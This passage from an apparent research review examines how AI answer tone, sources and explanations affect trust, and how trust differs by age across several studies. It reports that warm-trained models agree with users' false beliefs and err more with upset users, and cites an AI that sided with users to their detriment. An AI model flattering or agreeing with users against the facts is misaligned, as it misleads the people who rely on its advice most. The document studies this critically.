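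The warm models were wrong more often than the original models on all four sets. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. It was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness, whether or not the question also included a false belief. Warm models would therefore lose the most accuracy with people who are upset, who probably most need careful advice.

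Warmth itself seems to cause the loss of accuracy. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests might miss the problem. Telling two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be able to sound warm with less loss of accuracy.

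Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models, so they did not measure whether people trusted the answers. Combining their results with Yazan's gives a rough idea of how warmth could affect which answers people follow. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and people accept half of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. They follow 10 wrong answers and 64 right ones. If warmth adds 7.4 errors and raises the odds of acceptance as much as in Yazan's experiment, people follow about 18 wrong answers. They still follow about 64 right ones, because there are fewer right answers but people accept a larger share of them.

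### The case for warmth

However, a warm tone may improve advice by encouraging people to say more. Someone who drinks heavily may be too embarrassed to tell a stern-sounding assistant when asking about paracetamol, and the answer will then be wrong for them. Checking the sources would not reveal the error, because they would be accurate for the question the person asked.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant's manner matters. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites research in which the formality of a chatbot's language affected the quality of the sensitive health information people gave it. It also describes an older study in which people with low health literacy used a conversational search tool to find clinical trials, which they had been unable to do with an ordinary search.

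In a study cited by Degachi and colleagues, people rated chatbots for mental wellbeing more highly with emojis, and chatbots for physical wellbeing more highly without them. In their own experiment with 57 people, they varied the warmth and formality of a health assistant and found that its persona affected how often people used the source pages. This effect depended on people's health literacy, so a single tone is unlikely to suit everyone.

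Returning to a warm assistant for help benefits people only if the advice is good. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the AI that took their side, but its advice made them less willing to mend a relationship. Willingness to return therefore can't count in favour of warmth without some measure of what people got from the advice.

The argument about disclosure is stronger, though none of these experiments measured disclosure and reliance together. It supports a kind manner while the assistant is learning about the problem, but not praise for the user's plan. A designer could try to make the assistant kind without the praise, but Ibrahim's results suggest that training a model to be kind can also make it agree with users more. After such training, the designer would need to retest the model's accuracy on questions in which users are upset or mistaken.

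### Which behaviours help people reject only wrong advice

The table puts the behaviours to one test: whether people accepted less wrong advice without accepting less right advice.

| Behaviour | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding sources to a bare answer | Down 10 points | Up 6 points |
| Adding sources to an explained answer | Down 6 points | Up 2 points |
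| Adding an explanation to a bare answer | Up 5 points | Up 11 points |
| Asking clarifying questions first | Up 13 points | Up 15 points |
| Warmer tone, same content | Odds about doubled | Odds nearly doubled |
| Contradiction in the explanation | Down 14 points | Not tested |
| Verification button | Credibility fell among users of the button | Not tested |

Only sources pass the test, and the evidence for them comes from a single experiment that used good sources. The table omits flattery because participants in Cheng's study never had to accept or reject an answer.

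An answer with links and no explanation passes the test, but it isn't necessarily the best design. In Kim's experiment, people rejected the most wrong answers when they had links and no explanation, but they accepted the most right answers when they had both. If those rates held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, leaving out the explanation would make people reject about 9 more wrong answers and 58 more right ones in every 1,000. Leaving it out is better only if following a wrong answer does nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true for the person with a possible ulcer, but it's very unlikely for someone looking up Brazil's population.

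## Age differences in trust and reliance

Experiments on advice usually report one average for all participants, which can hide differences between teenagers, students and pensioners. Age groups might differ in how much they trust an assistant, how often they follow its advice, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Most research on age covers only trust.

Older and younger adults can differ in how readily they accept advice without differing in how well they tell right advice from wrong. Suppose younger adults follow 80% of an assistant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while older adults follow 90% and 67%. The older adults follow more advice of both kinds, but d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.84 in both groups.

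### Ratings of a chatbot that was always right

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 1,485 US adults in four generations. Each person sent a simulated chatbot 20 prewritten questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. One question was whether to take Topamax when already taking Tylenol (paracetamol). After each reply, people rated its accuracy and risk and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was.

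The table compares each generation's odds of giving a higher rating with the average for all four generations. A value of 1 means no difference from the average.

| Generation | Ages | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials | 27–42 | No significant difference | 1.38 |
| Gen X | 43–57 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | No significant difference | 0.80 |

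Gen Z trusted the system least. The odds of giving a higher trust rating were about 1.9 times as high for Gen X as for Gen Z. But trust did not rise steadily with age. Baby Boomers, the oldest group, and Gen Z, the youngest, both rated the answers as less accurate than average. Baby Boomers also found the system more human-like than average, so seeing a chatbot as human-like doesn't necessarily make people believe it more.

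As far as the researchers knew, every answer in the experiment was accurate, so Gen Z's low ratings were too harsh on these answers. Because the experiment included no wrong answers, it can't show whether Gen Z was using good judgement, and would have rated wrong answers much lower still, or was generally reluctant to believe chatbots.

The paper's table of participants also gives the Millennials' mean age as 24.7, which is impossible for a group aged 27 to 42. This may be a misprint for 34.7. If the group did include younger people, the comparison between Millennials and Gen Z would be unreliable.

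Half of the participants heard a synthetic voice read the replies aloud as the text appeared. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by 12%, and Cohn and colleagues found no sign that this effect differed by age. The words were the same either way, so the voice gave people no extra reason to believe them. It might also make wrong answers more believable to people of any age.

The researchers also varied whether replies began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". This made no detectable difference to trust or perceived accuracy. People saw the same opening 20 times, though, and may have stopped noticing it.

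Age made no overall difference to whether people said they would check an answer, but it did affect which answers they would check. With each additional 17 years or so of age, the odds of wanting to check rose by 40% for medication and 15% for health, but fell by 24% for cooking and slightly for travel and careers. A survey about only medication or only cooking would therefore have given a misleading picture of how careful older people are. Their choices seem sensible, since they are more likely to be taking several medicines and so have more to lose from a mistake. But people only said what they would do, and the study included no wrong answers for them to catch.

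### Surveys in which trust falls with age

Other surveys have found the opposite pattern. *Older Adults’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,008 US adults aged 18 to 96. In its preliminary results, average trust in AI advice declined with age. Among people aged 60 and over, 36% considered AI a valid source of advice, and 34.7% did not trust it at all to give good advice.

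Trust declined very strongly with age in a Polish survey from spring 2026. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults, recruited almost entirely through Instagram. Among the 880 who had used AI for health, the rank correlation between age and trust was −0.76, where −1 would mean that older people never gave a higher rating than younger people.

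| Age | Health users of AI | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 138 | 4.09 |
| 25–34 | 267 | 4.21 |
| 35–44 | 221 | 2.91 |
| 45–54 | 128 | 2.52 |
| 55–64 | 93 | 2.17 |
| 65 and over | 33 | 1.76 |

More than half of the total fall occurs between the 25–34 and 35–44 groups. Gradual ageing is unlikely to produce such a sudden drop. The younger and older respondents may have come from different kinds of Instagram account, but everyone used the same survey link, so the researchers could not check this.

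None of the survey's 1,044 respondents, including the young people who gave AI high trust ratings, said they would trust the AI over a doctor who contradicted it. Someone who rates their trust in AI at 4 out of 5 may therefore still expect to follow a doctor over it.

### Why the surveys disagree

Differences in who took part could create or hide an age gap. Suppose that, at every age, people who use AI rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5 and people who don't use it rate theirs at 2. If 90% of younger adults and 30% of older adults are users, a survey of the whole population will find average trust of 3.8 among younger adults and 2.6 among older adults. A survey of users alone will find an average of 4 in both groups.

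This may explain part of the contrast between the American studies. Only 28.3% of the people aged 60 and over in Cerino's survey had used AI-enabled technology, whereas Cohn's study required experience with voice technology, which probably excluded many older people who avoid new devices. The same factor can't explain the Polish result, because the age gradient was almost identical with and without the people who had never used AI for health.

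The tasks also differed. Cohn's participants rated a system after seeing 20 of its answers, all of them sound. In the two surveys, people gave an opinion of AI in general, based on whatever they had used or heard about. An older person who distrusts AI because of its reputation may be pleasantly surprised by a series of good answers.

Even within Cohn's study, the pattern depended on the wording of the question. Gen X gave the highest ratings for trustworthiness, and Millennials for accuracy. Trust based on qualities such as honesty and good intentions seemed to rise steadily with age, but the four items in that measure had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.47). A headline that one generation "trusts AI more" may mostly reflect which item the researchers chose.

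Experience with AI could raise or lower trust in it. Cohn and colleagues suggest that young people may be more aware of chatbots' errors because they have had more exposure to AI. In a study in Poland, however, more frequent users of AI trusted it more. They might have learned to trust it through use, or used it more because they already trusted it. Neither study followed people over time to find out which.

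### Changing a judgement after a counterargument

Studies of what people do after hearing from an AI are much rarer. The closest comparison of younger and older adults comes from Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. In Japan, they tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 on two moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (the switch dilemma), and whether it is right to push a man to his death to stop the trolley and save five (the footbridge dilemma).

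After judging a dilemma, each participant watched a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument, read it aloud and judged the dilemma again. The researchers had prepared arguments for both sides, so participants always saw one that opposed their judgement.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a language model | 84% | 12% |
| Trust in AI (out of 35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Reversed their judgement on the switch | 23% | 39% |
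| Reversed their judgement on the footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The two age groups reported almost the same trust in AI. The odds of reversing a judgement were about 1.7 times as high for older adults, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is not good evidence that the groups were equally persuadable, because the researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.5 or higher.

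The result was clearer when shifts short of a reversal were also counted. On the switch dilemma, older adults moved significantly further along the six-point scale than the students did, even though they had been more confident in their first judgements. Confident people are usually harder to persuade, and that was true here too, since participants who were less sure about the switch dilemma were more likely to reverse their answer.

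Older adults who reversed their judgement on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't. This pattern did not appear on the switch dilemma, or among the students on either dilemma. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people who find it harder to reason through a difficult problem may leave some of the reasoning to the AI. General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their judgement.

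The study had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading anything, so some of the changes may have come from simply thinking again. It also had no human-written counterarguments, which might have swayed older adults just as much. Because the dilemmas have no correct answer, changing one's mind may show careful listening or undue deference, and the study can't show whether older adults would give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

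In the Polish survey, 28% of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit reported that they had at some point given up a visit because the AI suggested it was unnecessary. The odds of having done so were about 1.9 times as high for each extra point of trust. After adjusting for trust and other factors, Wójcik and colleagues found no clear association between age and giving up a visit. Age could still matter. If young people trust AI more and therefore skip more visits, adjusting for trust removes that difference. The survey also doesn't show how many of the skipped visits were needed.

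### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared how much people of different ages trusted an AI's explanations for right and wrong answers. Each of 205 adults saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with the AI's answer and a persuasive explanation. The answer was right for ten questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each explanation on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much lower average trust was when the answer was wrong.

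| Age | People | Fall in trust for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 84 | 0.14 |
| 25–34 | 39 | 0.51 |
| 35–44 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 45–54 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 55–64 | 22 | 0.57 |
| 65 and over | 5 | 1.07 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to misleading explanations decreases with age. Their figures mostly show a difference between people under 25 and everyone else, with very little change between 25 and 64. The large drop in susceptibility in the oldest group is based on five people. One of them was unusually sceptical and contributed 40 ratings, but the analysis treated all the group's ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

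Age may not be the cause of the difference either. The researchers recruited from a US university and from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so many of the youngest participants were probably students. People with some college education but no bachelor's degree also lowered their trust very little for wrong answers (by 0.19), and many of them may have been the same young participants.

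Knowledge explains older participants' advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones more plausibly than age itself does. When people said they had judged an answer mainly by the explanation, they rated right and wrong answers almost equally, at 4.59 and 4.53. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Older participants relied on their own knowledge more, so their advantage might disappear on a subject that young people know better. It might also not appear in behaviour, since this study measured only ratings.

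Earlier research on automated cars suggests the opposite. Cohn and colleagues describe a study in which people aged 18 to 51 and people aged 65 to 87 rated their trust in self-driving cars in imagined situations. Overall trust did not differ between the groups, and both trusted reliable cars more. But the older group lowered its trust less when the technology failed, so by that measure its trust was less well matched to the car's performance.

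Both findings could be right because the tasks required different skills. In the car scenarios, people knew that the technology had failed and only had to decide how much it mattered. Fan's participants had to notice the error themselves. An older person could be good at spotting a false statement about a familiar subject but slow to change their opinion of the machine that made it.

### Selective trust in children

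Children depend on other people for most of what they learn, so psychologists have studied how they choose whom to believe. In the standard selective-trust experiment, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. Both then give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, and the child has to say what it is called. By about the age of four, children usually choose the name given by the person who named the familiar objects correctly.

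Children also respond to how confident a speaker seems, which can conflict with how accurate the speaker has been. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds. When nothing else distinguished two speakers, the children preferred the confident one to the hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children were more likely than younger ones to favour the accurate speaker.

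A more demanding skill is noticing whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) found in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* that adults rated speakers lower for being confident when wrong, but five- and six-year-olds did not. Adults lost this ability when they had to do another task at the same time. A chatbot that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong may therefore be more useful to an attentive adult than to a young child, who might prefer a chatbot that never hedges.

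In the standard selective-trust experiment, a child chooses between one speaker who has been reliable and another who has not. Judging a chatbot's advice is harder because the user has a single source that is right most of the time and has to work out which of its answers are wrong. A child could choose the reliable speaker every time in the experiment and still believe everything a generally reliable chatbot produced.

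Findings on whether older children trust machines more are mixed. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that very young children prefer reliable computers to unreliable ones. They also cite work in which older children were less inclined to treat machines as human but more likely to trust the information they gave. In another cited study, school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and this scepticism increased with age. These results are compatible if children learn to expect machines to be right and then react strongly when one is visibly wrong. Chatbots' errors are often much harder to notice than a robot calling a ball a shoe.

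### Chatbots that children build

Ozturk and colleagues studied what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy by having them build their own. In workshops, 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots, writing rules for them and setting traits such as confidence and transparency to low, medium or high. A confident chatbot stated its answers firmly, and a transparent one explained its limits and sources.

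| School level | Chatbots | Confidence (1 to 3) | Transparency (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The oldest pupils chose settings with less confidence and more transparency. This resembles the shift from confidence to accuracy that preschool children make a decade earlier. However, the groups attended very different programmes. The youngest had three weeks of daily lessons with a talking toy, the middle group had a two-day camp, and the oldest had weekly online sessions. The programmes may have influenced the settings as much as age did.

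Some of the younger pupils understood confidence better than their settings suggest. Middle-school pupils set up ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil clearly knew that a chatbot can sound sure and be mistaken, and turned confidence up for a chatbot that was meant to be wrong. The same pupil set confidence to medium for an academic chatbot so that it would accept corrections.

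Another pupil called two chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do", although one of them was meant to give wrong answers. This use of the word is reasonable, since a machine that reliably does its job is predictable. But it could make a trust questionnaire misleading, because a child might rate a chatbot highly for doing what its maker intended without believing its answers.

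The workshop platform also inserted fluent but false answers when a pupil's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent. That suits a lesson about hallucinations, but it would not allow a fair comparison between age groups, because pupils who wrote clearer instructions saw fewer errors, and older pupils may well have written clearer ones.

In an experiment that Ozturk and colleagues cite, learners using a chatbot often missed its errors, but they adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. This means they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if they still adopted right answers as often as before.

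Research on teenagers has relied mainly on ratings. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and also interviewed some teenagers. Students who scored higher on psychological resilience, the ability to recover from difficulties, trusted chatbots more. The link between social anxiety and trust varied with age. In the interviews, teenagers generally reported fairly high trust and tended to overestimate their knowledge of AI.

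Resilient students might trust chatbots more because they feel able to cope with a mistake. That would be a healthy kind of trust, but a rating can't show whether it is the reason. For one item on the scale, students rate whether they could depend on a chatbot "completely", so a student who expects more than any chatbot can deliver gets a higher trust score. Most of the students used chatbots for schoolwork, and Qiu and colleagues saw no sign of the intense emotional trust described in some news reports. Their results may not apply to teenagers who turn to a chatbot for comfort.

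### Age and what goes with it

A single survey can't separate the effect of age from the effect of generation, because anyone aged 20 in 2026 was born around 2006. If Gen Z's low trust comes from being young, it should fade as they get older. If it comes from growing up with social media and chatbots, they may keep it for life.

Cohn and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age and generation by testing whether grouping people into four generations fitted their ratings better than a straight line through their ages. It did for ratings of trustworthiness and accuracy. But accuracy ratings rose from Gen Z to Millennials and then fell, and four age brackets would fit such a curve better than a straight line even if birth year had no effect.

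Experience with AI is hard to separate from age. In the Japanese study, only nine older adults had used a language model and only nine younger adults had not, so any adjustment for experience rests on those 18 people. Older adults may have moved further because of their age, or because they were seeing ChatGPT for the first time and found it impressive.

Health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information, also matters. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 US adults aged 50 and over. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, people with inadequate health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of having used ChatGPT for medical information. Use did not differ significantly between people in their fifties, sixties, and seventies or older, though only 42 people were 70 or older.

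The people who use ChatGPT for medical questions may include many who would struggle to check the answers. But people with graduate degrees also had higher odds of using it than those with no education beyond high school. Two older people who ask ChatGPT about their medicines equally often could differ greatly in their ability to catch a mistake. Reading Turchioe and colleagues measured only use, so their survey can't show whether either person would follow wrong advice.

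Age affects some cognitive abilities more than others. In the Japanese study, older adults did much worse than students on tests of speed and of reasoning with shapes, but about as well on vocabulary. Older people may have an advantage, like that of the most experienced radiologists, when they can detect wrong advice from long-held knowledge, but a disadvantage when they have to compare several figures quickly.

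Full-scale IQ, the usual summary score, can also be misleading because it compares people with others of their own age. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same IQ may differ a lot in speed and memory. Tamura and colleagues adjusted for this score, so their analysis did not separate the effects of age from those of speed and memory.

### How to test whether discrimination changes with age

An experiment on age differences in trust and reliance would need to randomly assign right and wrong AI answers and include an unaided comparison group at each age. The researchers would then compare age groups on d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and on acceptance bias, their overall tendency to accept answers.

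The choice of questions matters more when a study compares age groups than when it covers only one. A quiz about music from the 1970s would make older people look better at catching errors, and one about video games would favour younger people. The researchers could use the comparison groups to find questions that all age groups answer equally well unaided. They should also include some that certain groups answer better than others, because real differences in knowledge affect who gets misled. Children would need to hear the questions as well as read them, so that slow reading doesn't look like poor judgement.

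To separate the effects of age and experience, the researchers would need to recruit many older people who often use chatbots and many younger people who seldom do. They could also give a random half of the newcomers some practice with the assistant first. If practice removed the age difference, unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause. Measuring health literacy, education, and raw scores on tests of memory and speed would help explain any remaining difference.

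The groups would also need to be much larger than five people. Suppose one age group follows 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.3 between that group and another. Each group would need to make about 630 decisions about right answers and 630 about wrong ones. If everyone judges ten of each, that takes at least 63 people per group, and more if people of the same age differ widely in ability.

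Separating the effects of age from those of generation would take years. Researchers could test the same people again after a decade, alongside new participants of the original ages. If people who were 20 in the first round judged advice at 30 much as the original 30-year-olds had, age would be the more likely explanation for the difference between the age groups. The researchers would have to reuse the assistant's original answers, because an assistant ten years newer would make different mistakes.
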